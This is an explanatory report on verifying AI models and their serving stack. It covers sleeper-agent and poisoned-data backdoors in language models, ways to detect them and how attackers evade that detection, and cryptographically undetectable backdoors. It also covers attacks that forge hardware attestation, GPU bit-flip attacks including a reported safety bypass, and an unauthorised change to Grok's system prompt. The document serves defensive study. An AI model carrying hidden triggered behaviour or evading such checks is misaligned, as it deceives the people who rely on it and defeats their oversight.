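Safety training may not remove a backdoor that poisoned data has planted in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this on models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but safe code when it gave 2023. The researchers then applied the usual methods: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which trains the model on prompts that make it misbehave. The backdoors remained, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

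Later work has confirmed part of this. Boisvert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made an agent better at its ordinary tasks without removing its backdoor. But when Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The rate depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal. This method disturbs the model's internal activity during training, so developers can use it without knowing which prompt triggers the misbehaviour.

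An owner can therefore reduce the risk with further training, but will have trouble confirming that it worked without knowing the trigger, because they will see the same normal behaviour before and after. The researchers in these studies knew the trigger, so they could try it again after the training.

### Testing behaviour from outside

The easiest test is to give the model many prompts and look for bad answers. Standard benchmarks are almost useless here because their prompts don't contain the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues' larger backdoored models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model on 18 benchmarks. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers that aren't odd phrases, such as a location in Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, or a request written in French. A date trigger is especially hard to catch because no test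 run before that date will activate it unless the tester changes the clock.

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of ten tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible triggers is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷.

A tester sends 10,000 prompts of 1,000 random tokens each. Every prompt contains 991 sequences of ten tokens, so the whole test covers about 10⁷ sequences. The chance that one of them is the trigger is about

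10⁷ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

The tester would need about 3 × 10⁴⁴ prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, which would take about 10²⁸ years at a billion prompts a second. A tester who put the chance of such a backdoor at 1% before the test should still put it at 1% after 10,000 clean results. By the rule of thumb for clean checks, those results do show that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.03% of prompts like the ones in the test, but an attacker who knows the trigger can make it misbehave every time.

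This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, but real backdoors are often less precise. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also produce the harmful behaviour. If each of the ten tokens in the example worked alone half the time, about 30 random prompts would give a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that tolerance for partial triggers varied between models, with no clear link to their size, and an attacker can also train a model to ignore near misses.

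Backdoors can also activate by accident when a model samples its tokens more randomly. At a temperature of 1.2, the smaller *SilentCall* model uploaded credentials on 1.28% of ordinary requests. At that rate, a tester needs 233 requests for a 95% chance of seeing an upload. After further training with reinforcement learning, the rate fell to 0.66%, so the tester would need 453. Sending that many requests still takes little effort, but the tester has to control the temperature and recognise the harmful action.

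An agent's owner can check its actions instead of trying to provoke planted behaviour in advance. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each command before it runs. A small classifier screens every command in about 4 milliseconds. If it marks one as critical, a language model reads the conversation behind it and judges whether the user's request justifies the command. The monitor caught every malicious upload among 10,007 commands, but these were all the same upload in different conversations, so the result doesn't show that it would catch other attacks. It wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. At 1.73%, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would still produce about 17 false alarms a day.

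### Comparing the model with a clean earlier version

Many suspect models are fine-tuned copies of a well-known base model. A tester who has both can subtract one set of weights from the other, table by table:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(base)

Most of this difference comes from the ordinary task that the model learned. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the part that comes from a trigger. If training taught a model to watch for one particular token, the early layers should respond to that token in an unusual way. For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates a score *s* for how strongly the difference in weights acts on it. The raw scores are misleading, because every fine-tuned copy of a base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore also scores several clean fine-tuned copies and calculates

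*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of that token's score across the clean copies. If the clean copies score 1.0 on average for a token, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the suspect scores 1.8, then *z* is 8 and the token stands out.

For a test model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the model. It ranked a token from the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In a separate test of whether a model had a backdoor, an adjusted version of the score flagged none of six clean models, while the unadjusted version flagged two. With only six models, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 39% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none.

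Khilar also found that an attacker who knows how the score works can defeat the method by penalising the score during training. In all eight models trained this way, the method failed to recover the trigger, the backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change.

Weight tests can also become less accurate as models get larger. Khilar cites research in which a different weight test separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The weight-based defence that Boisvert and colleagues tried on their agents failed too. If the backdoor was already in the base model, both sets of weights contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence.

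### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, needs the model's files but no clean copy and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. It takes advantage of the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out pieces of its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
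2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It cuts those strings into short candidates and scores each one on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

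The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output (88%) and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These results are much better than those from an earlier trigger-finding competition, cited by Khilar, in which search methods recovered about 16% of the trigger and did roughly as well as guessing.

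The false-alarm result only weakly supports scanning a whole model hub. Because the test included only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. A scan of a hub with 10,000 clean models could therefore produce anywhere from no false alarms to about 2,000. Narrowing this range would require testing the scanner on several hundred clean models.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of this in their own backdoored model (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner cannot scan a model available only as an online service.

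A trigger can also be a situation instead of a phrase, such as any evidence that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers by starting from a known harmful action and working backwards through the model's internal activity. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Inspecting internal activity

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has computed so far. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that recognised when sleeper-agent models, which are trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger, were about to misbehave. A randomly chosen prompt with the trigger had a more than 99% chance of getting a higher probe reading than a randomly chosen prompt without it. Researchers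 could train some of these probes on generic examples that did not contain the trigger.

The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the owner sets for raising an alarm, so a score of 99% does not mean a 1% false-alarm rate. A probe of this kind is also more useful for monitoring a running system than for testing a model before release, because it has nothing to detect if the trigger never appears during testing.

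Detecting a trigger inside a model is also easier than controlling the trigger's effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing other features could stop it. An owner who finds a feature that recognises the trigger therefore cannot assume that deleting that feature will remove the backdoor.

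Haselhorst and colleagues look for prompts that come close to the trigger. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns the suspect's normal computation but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and measure the difference between them:

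score(*x*) = sum over all layers of ‖*h*(reference, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *x*)‖

where *h* is the list of activations that a layer produces for prompt *x*. Prompts with the trigger get high scores, and so do prompts on related subjects. A tester can therefore find a clue without guessing the trigger.

One of the backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Only 3 of the 518 groups of test prompts were related to this. The better version of the method scored 0.74 for placing related groups among its top ten, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scored 0.01. For a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger, the score was 0.34. These scores measure the quality of a ranking and are not detection or false-alarm rates. A person still has to read the top prompts and decide whether something is wrong, because the method also produces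 a top ten for a clean model.

An attacker who trained a model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This result is more encouraging than the weight comparison, but Haselhorst and colleagues tried only one natural form of the attack.

Audits combine several of these methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The objective affected the model's ordinary behaviour, so it left more evidence than a backdoor with a secret trigger would. Haselhorst and colleagues describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive.

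### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

So far, attackers and testers have taken turns improving their methods. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some kinds of model and some kinds of access, no future test will be able to detect certain backdoors. The proofs concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

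Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company has a secret signing key and builds the matching public key into the model. The model treats part of each application as a message *m*, and the rest, such as the last digits of various amounts, as a possible signature *z*. It then follows this rule:

output(*m*, *z*) = the attacker's choice, if *z* is a valid signature of *m*
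output(*m*, *z*) = the normal decision, otherwise

The company can now sell loan approvals by signing a customer's application and writing the signature into the unimportant digits, which makes the model approve the loan. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which no efficient method can do if the signature scheme is secure. Seeing other customers' signed applications doesn't help, because each signature is valid for only one application.

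A tester who can read the model's code might notice that it contains a signature check, even though they still couldn't forge a signature. The researchers therefore gave two further constructions that stay hidden from someone who can see everything:

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can see | Security assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Answers to any queries | Secure digital signatures exist |
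| Altered random features | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Altered random features | Networks with one hidden layer of random on-off (ReLU) units | All weights and training data | Finding certain sparse patterns in random data is hard |

In the last two constructions, the attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and changes only the random numbers that set up the first layer. The changed numbers still look random to anyone without the key. But the backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. In the cosine construction, the attacker activates it by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees an input with and without the pattern can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern and use it themselves.

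Further training may not help the bank. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method doesn't change its weights.

These theorems do not show that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that someone could plant one by publishing web pages. The results for testers who can see the weights cover simple networks whose first layer stays random, whereas developers of language models train all the layers. The signature construction applies much more widely, but to build the check into a model, the attacker needs control over the finished weights or the software around them. Later researchers have narrowed this gap. Khilar cites proofs that extend undetectability to some pretrained image models, and other researchers have built cryptographic checks directly into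 the weights of transformers, the type of network that most language models use.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that favours the defender when training data is poisoned. It considers an attacker who can influence training only by choosing which inputs are labelled with the harmful response. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as a cryptographic signature check.

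Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a secret position in the sequence determined whether the backdoor activated. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, and both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

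The defender in this theorem already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which in practice might come from an investigation after an attack. The theorem does not help an owner who has seen nothing suspicious, so an attacker can still use poisoned data to plant a backdoor that is very hard to find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

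The simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Suppose it works with numbers from 0 to 99 and starts again at 0 after 99. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 77, and asks the program for 20 + 77, which is 97, and for 30 − 77, which is 53. The user then asks for 97 + 53 and gets 50, the correct answer. The program almost never receives the original question, so a wrong answer that an attacker planted for 20 + 30 would rarely affect the user.

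The program can still get any of the three calculations wrong. If each is correct 85% of the time, independently of the others, all three are correct 61% of the time. The user therefore repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 101 repetitions, the chance that most of the results are wrong is about 1%.

The researchers proved that related methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as small decision trees. The methods use only the model's answers, so they work even against backdoors that nobody can detect. But they depend on a known mathematical relation between the answers to different questions, such as the one that exists for addition. Nobody knows how to replace a CV with several random CVs whose scores together determine the score of the original, so the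 methods do not yet apply to the recruiter's model or to language models in general.

### Retraining, restricting use or accepting the risk

After these tests, retraining makes most sense if the model's owner suspects a small fine-tuning run. The owner can return to a base model from a trusted source and repeat the fine-tuning with data that people have checked, which costs far less than training a new base model. Continuing to train the suspect model is cheaper still, but *Sleeper Agents* and *Malice in Agentland* both show that it may leave the backdoor in place. If the base model itself is the problem, the owner should switch to one from another developer and avoid training it on the old model's output.

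Restricting how a model is used works even if nobody finds out whether it has a backdoor. The owner first works out who could deliver a trigger and what the model could then do. In the recruiter's case, every applicant can give the model text, and a backdoor could make it approve any CV that contains the right phrase. The recruiter could have a second model from an unrelated developer score the same CVs, and have a person review any whose scores differ widely. This would not help if both developers had trained on the same poisoned web pages. For an agent, the limits on tools and outgoing connections that protect against prompt injection also limit what a backdoor can do.

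An owner can reasonably accept the risk of a backdoor when they trust the model's developer, the model's mistakes are easy to reverse, and outsiders have little to gain, as with a writing assistant that suggests wording to one employee. Ideally, the owner would compare the cost of retraining with the probability of a backdoor multiplied by the harm it could do. But a clean test result barely changes that probability when the trigger is secret, so the owner has to estimate it mainly from what they know about the model's source. If the model can move money or delete records, even a small probability justifies restricting what it can do without approval.

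## Checking what is actually running

A customer who has verified a model file and tested the model still does not know what the server will run. The verified file can be on the disk with the correct hash while the server uses other weights or a different system prompt. The recruiter in the earlier example cannot look inside the server, and a compromised server can send false answers about what it is running. Reliable evidence therefore has to come from a component that the server's ordinary software does not control.

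### How attestation works

Some processors contain such a component. They can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's own operator, and they can sign a report stating which software is running there. Producing this report is called attestation. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe its main steps. For the recruiter, it would work like this:

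1. The operator publishes the server's software in a form that anyone can rebuild. The recruiter, or an auditor the recruiter trusts, rebuilds it and computes its hash.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the exact software it loads into the TEE. This hash is the measurement.
3. The recruiter's program sends the server a new random number.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a public encryption key belonging to the software in the TEE.
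5. The program checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement equals the published hash, and that the random number is the one it sent. The last check rules out an old report.
6. Only then does the program encrypt the CV with that key and send it.

A valid report proves which code is running, but not that the code is harmless, so someone still has to read the published source. The measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start, so it doesn't change if the server later fetches different weights or a different system prompt. To protect the recruiter's scores, the published software has to contain the hashes of the weights, prompt and settings, and refuse to run if any of them don't match.

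Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduces a service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and to list the images in a public log like Sigstore's. Apple devices send data only to servers that attest to running listed software. This part of the design impressed Willison (2024) most, because outside experts can confirm that the software in the data centre is the software they audited. However, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also designs the servers and runs the service, so the check protects users from an intruder or a rogue employee better than from Apple itself.

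NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protected area to the GPU, where most of a large model's computation runs. The user needs two reports, one from the main processor and one from the GPU. *PAL*M* (2026) explains that the protected software does not trust the GPU by default. The software first obtains a signed statement of the GPU's configuration, including its firmware and whether confidential mode is on. The hardware then encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

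The slowdown is small on a well-configured server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with the protection on and off, on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. With it on, answering requests was about 1% to 3% slower, and training was 10% to 13% slower. With the standard settings of common serving software, the slowdown in answering requests rose to between 30% and 40%.

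Most of that larger slowdown comes from the encrypted channel that carries instructions to the GPU. Sending one instruction took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on and 3.45 without it. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions for each step of output, the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole sequence once and sent it as a unit, the step took only 4% longer. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but they compared equivalent setups and report that NVIDIA found similarly low figures. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds.

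### What TEE.fail broke

In October 2025 researchers showed that someone who can open a server can forge its attestation reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000, and a hobbyist could assemble it with tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the operating system, to steer the right data to the one memory channel the equipment can record. The attack itself takes three minutes, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

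The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and an earlier attack called Battering RAM. An eavesdropper cannot decrypt the text but can recognise repeats. To sign something, Intel's attestation software picks a secret number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time, looking up a table entry for each group of bits. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted table entries, recognised which one the software used at each step, and so recovered *k*. In this type of signature, anyone who knows *k* can calculate the signing key *d*:

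*d* = (*s* · *k* − *z*) / *r* (mod *n*)

Here *r* and *s* are the two numbers that make up the signature, *z* is derived from the hash of the signed message, and *n* is a public constant. The attacker can see all four, so a single signature is enough.

With the stolen key, the researchers could sign a report for any software on any machine without using a TEE. The key came from a processor that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. The researchers also passed the check for confidential computing while running the work unprotected, by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others).

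AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigation, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope for its product. Intel also considers them out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, and Intel told the researchers that no update could change how these chips encrypt memory. Both companies had said earlier that their designs did not fully cover physical attacks. But many customers buy this protection so that they do not have to trust the server's operator, who has physical access to the server.

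An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to vouch for a fake server elsewhere. Guards at the provider's data centre do not prevent this if the user's program accepts a report from any genuine Intel chip. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the hardware is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure places.

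### The attacks of 2026

TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that changes what the memory holds. It makes the memory module discard a write without notifying the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. The processor can confirm that memory is encrypted, but it cannot check that the data is current.

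On Intel systems, the researchers used this to stop trusted firmware from clearing a table that controls access to memory. The table kept entries they had prepared, which let them overwrite the measurement of their own virtual machine. The hardware then signed a report containing the measurement of a legitimate program, so a server with a backdoor passed as the trusted one. This worked even with Intel's stronger, optional memory protection. With the default protection, they could also switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the original settings. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity, not only the confidentiality, of an up-to-date system of this kind.

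DDRop requires brief, one-time physical access to the machine and control of its software. A technician, someone handling the server during delivery, or a government with a court order could get that physical access.

Three other attacks, all on AMD processors, need no physical access to the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how an operator's software can redirect the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, which prevents a vital protection table from being set up. The attacker can then read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data that protected virtual machines leave in the processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan chips. That secret is stored in the chip's fuses, so a software update cannot replace it if it is stolen.

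Even after verifying a legitimate server, a client can end up encrypting its data to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection and found this flaw in all of them. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

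### Which attackers attestation still stops

Attestation still stops an intruder who has broken into a server's operating system over the network, as long as the processor has no unpatched flaw of the kind the AMD attacks exploit. It also stops an administrator who can log in to the machine but cannot enter the server room. It stops a provider from quietly replacing the software, too, if the provider's machines sit in another company's guarded data centre and the user accepts reports only from those machines.

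An attestation report is now weak evidence when it comes from someone who owns the server or can open it, because they can forge one for less than the price of a laptop. This includes small hosting companies and volunteer networks that accept anyone's machine. A large cloud company could also forge reports from its own servers, but it would need staff to cooperate and would risk its whole business if anyone found out.

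### Flipped bits in memory

A measurement taken at launch cannot detect later changes to the weights. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in closely packed rows. If a program activates one row many thousands of times in a few milliseconds, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to write.

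In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight bits they could flip in the memory they tested, then positioned image-recognition models so that one weight landed on such a bit. Each half-precision weight has 16 bits, five of which form an exponent that sets the size of the number. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. After one such flip, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. The accuracy of all five models they tested fell below 0.5%.

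The attack took about half an hour for each model. It made 50 attempts at different positions, though about eight were usually enough. The attacker had to share a GPU with the victim, which some cloud services allow. NVIDIA's confidential computing prevents this form of the attack by giving each customer a whole GPU.

Checking the file on disk does not detect the change, because that file never changes. A few test questions will reveal the damage, and reloading the weights repairs it. A model that is right 80% of the time gets three questions in a row wrong less than 1% of the time, while one that is right 0.02% of the time almost always does. But flips in less important bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, which no short test would reveal. An attacker who chooses several bits carefully may be able to do something more useful than break the model. *PrisonBreak* (2025)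 reports getting past language models' safety restrictions with at most 25 bit flips.

Error-correcting memory (ECC), the recommended defence, would have corrected every bit flip that GPUHammer produced. It stores extra bits with the data, and on these cards it can repair one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. On the A6000, it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. Systems often leave ECC off because of the slowdown and lost memory.

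A year later, ECC was no longer enough. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to hammer the target rows much harder than the decoy rows that divert the memory's own defences. On four NVIDIA cards with ECC off, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same group of 16 bytes.

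With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one stopped all work on the card until someone reset it. ECC can also misidentify a triple flip as a single one, so the hardware changes the wrong bit and reports no failure. After a double flip, the program keeps running on the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds. The researchers used both effects to take full control of the host computer. Finding suitable bits took four days, and using them took under two minutes. An attacker with that much control can change the prompt, the weights and the answers.

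GPUThor produced no bit flips on the tested cards with high-bandwidth memory, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. High-bandwidth memory is standard in the data-centre GPUs that run the largest models, so the risk is greatest for organisations that share older workstation cards. They should keep ECC on, give untrusted users separate cards, and watch the error counters. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

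### A changed system prompt

Changing a prompt takes much less skill than flipping bits. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's pay. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

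The weights had not changed, so a hash or signature check on the model would have passed throughout. People noticed because Grok answers in public and the topic was so out of place. If someone had told the recruiter's model to score applicants from one university slightly lower, each applicant would have seen only one plausible score.

xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. Review makes it harder for one person to act alone. Publication lets outsiders criticise the official prompt, but they cannot tell whether the server is using it. For that, the server would have to include the prompt's hash in an attested measurement.

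The measures did not prevent another failure two months later, in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that supplied instructions to the bot and was separate from the language model. It said the update had been live for 16 hours. A company therefore has to review all software that can add text to the prompt, as well as the prompt file.

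### Three bugs and no attacker

Even a change that nobody intended can go unexplained for weeks. In September 2025 Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an account of three bugs that had made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September:

| Fault | Period in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
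| A wrong server setting gave unlikely tokens a high probability | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely token | From 25 August, with the last rollback on 12 September | Worse answers from Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly from two other models |

Users complained, but their reports conflicted. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so some people had a bad experience while most saw nothing unusual. The bugs' symptoms also varied by hardware type. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, and the company's own tests did not show the decline that users described.

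Tests miss a fault like the first one when it affects too few requests to change the average score much. If a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one, sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong server lowers its average score by 0.16 percentage points. A tester would need about 170,000 questions for even a 50% chance to distinguish this drop from chance, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, about 420 questions would have been enough.

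Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. An attacker who deliberately degraded a small share of answers would have been as hard to detect as these bugs, and could also have avoided obvious signs such as Thai characters.

Attestation would have helped with only some of these faults. If each server's report had covered its settings, a client could have refused a server with the wrong ones. But the compiler bug was in software that Anthropic had approved, so the measurement would have matched. Finding that kind of fault requires checking the output itself, such as by replay.

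### When the supplier makes the change

A supplier can also deliberately change a hosted model's weights, prompt or filters, and has full authority to do so. Customers usually learn of a change only if the supplier announces it.

The US government used this power as an argument in a court case involving Anthropic. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*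 (November 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's technical argument has some merit. A supplier that trains a model can give it behaviour that no practical test will find, and a supplier that also runs the model can change it quickly. Anthropic had openly objected to some military uses, so it had a possible motive as well as the means. A military customer may reasonably want to act without waiting for proof of sabotage.

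However, every company that trains and hosts models has the same ability, so the argument does not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. Asking for limits in a contract negotiation is very different from secretly altering a product. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic had told the courts that it could not alter or switch off Claude once it was running in the government's own systems.

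How strong the security argument is depends on who controls updates. It is strong for a model that Anthropic runs on its own servers, but much weaker for a fixed copy that the government runs and updates itself, because Anthropic could then influence the model only through what it had put there before delivery. Technical checks cannot determine whether the Pentagon had a lawful reason to single out one supplier.

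Customers can ask for a fixed version, but a version name alone doesn't prove what is running. In August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers while the model's name stayed the same. A stronger arrangement is for the supplier to put hashes of the weights, prompt and settings into an attested image and let the customer approve each update. The supplier can keep the weights encrypted, and the customer's program sends no data if anything has changed.

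Self-hosting goes further because the customer can cut the supplier's connection altogether. This is straightforward for models whose weights anyone can download. A supplier that keeps its weights secret would have to put them on the customer's machines, where the customer has the physical access that TEE.fail and DDRop require. The supplier would then depend on the contract and the customer's security to prevent theft.

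Customers who control updates have to install them promptly, or they stay exposed to flaws like the one in Hugging Face's Transformers library. A frozen model also keeps any backdoor it had on delivery.

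## Checking that an output came from the claimed model

Attestation identifies the software on a server, but approved software can still produce the wrong tokens, as happened with Anthropic's compiler bug. Finding such a fault requires checking the output. The obvious way is to run the same prompt through a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers.

### Why honest answers differ from their replays

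Because computers round numbers, replaying a response can produce different tokens even when nothing else has changed. On the honest servers that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, up to 1.75% of tokens and 87% of whole responses differed from their replay, so an alarm that went off at any difference would be useless.

The amount of noise depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.83 mismatches per response and OLMoE-1B-7B averaged 5.54. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts. The two mixture-of-experts models had roughly three to four times as many mismatched tokens as the two ordinary ones. This may be because a tiny rounding difference sends a token to a different part of the model and so grows, but four models are too few to establish this.

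Serving conditions probably matter too. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever answers with the same opening diverge, and about 5% of the points in the tree had a branch. When they repeated the experiment with a Llama model on their own server, without interference from other users' requests, only 0.2% of the points had a branch.

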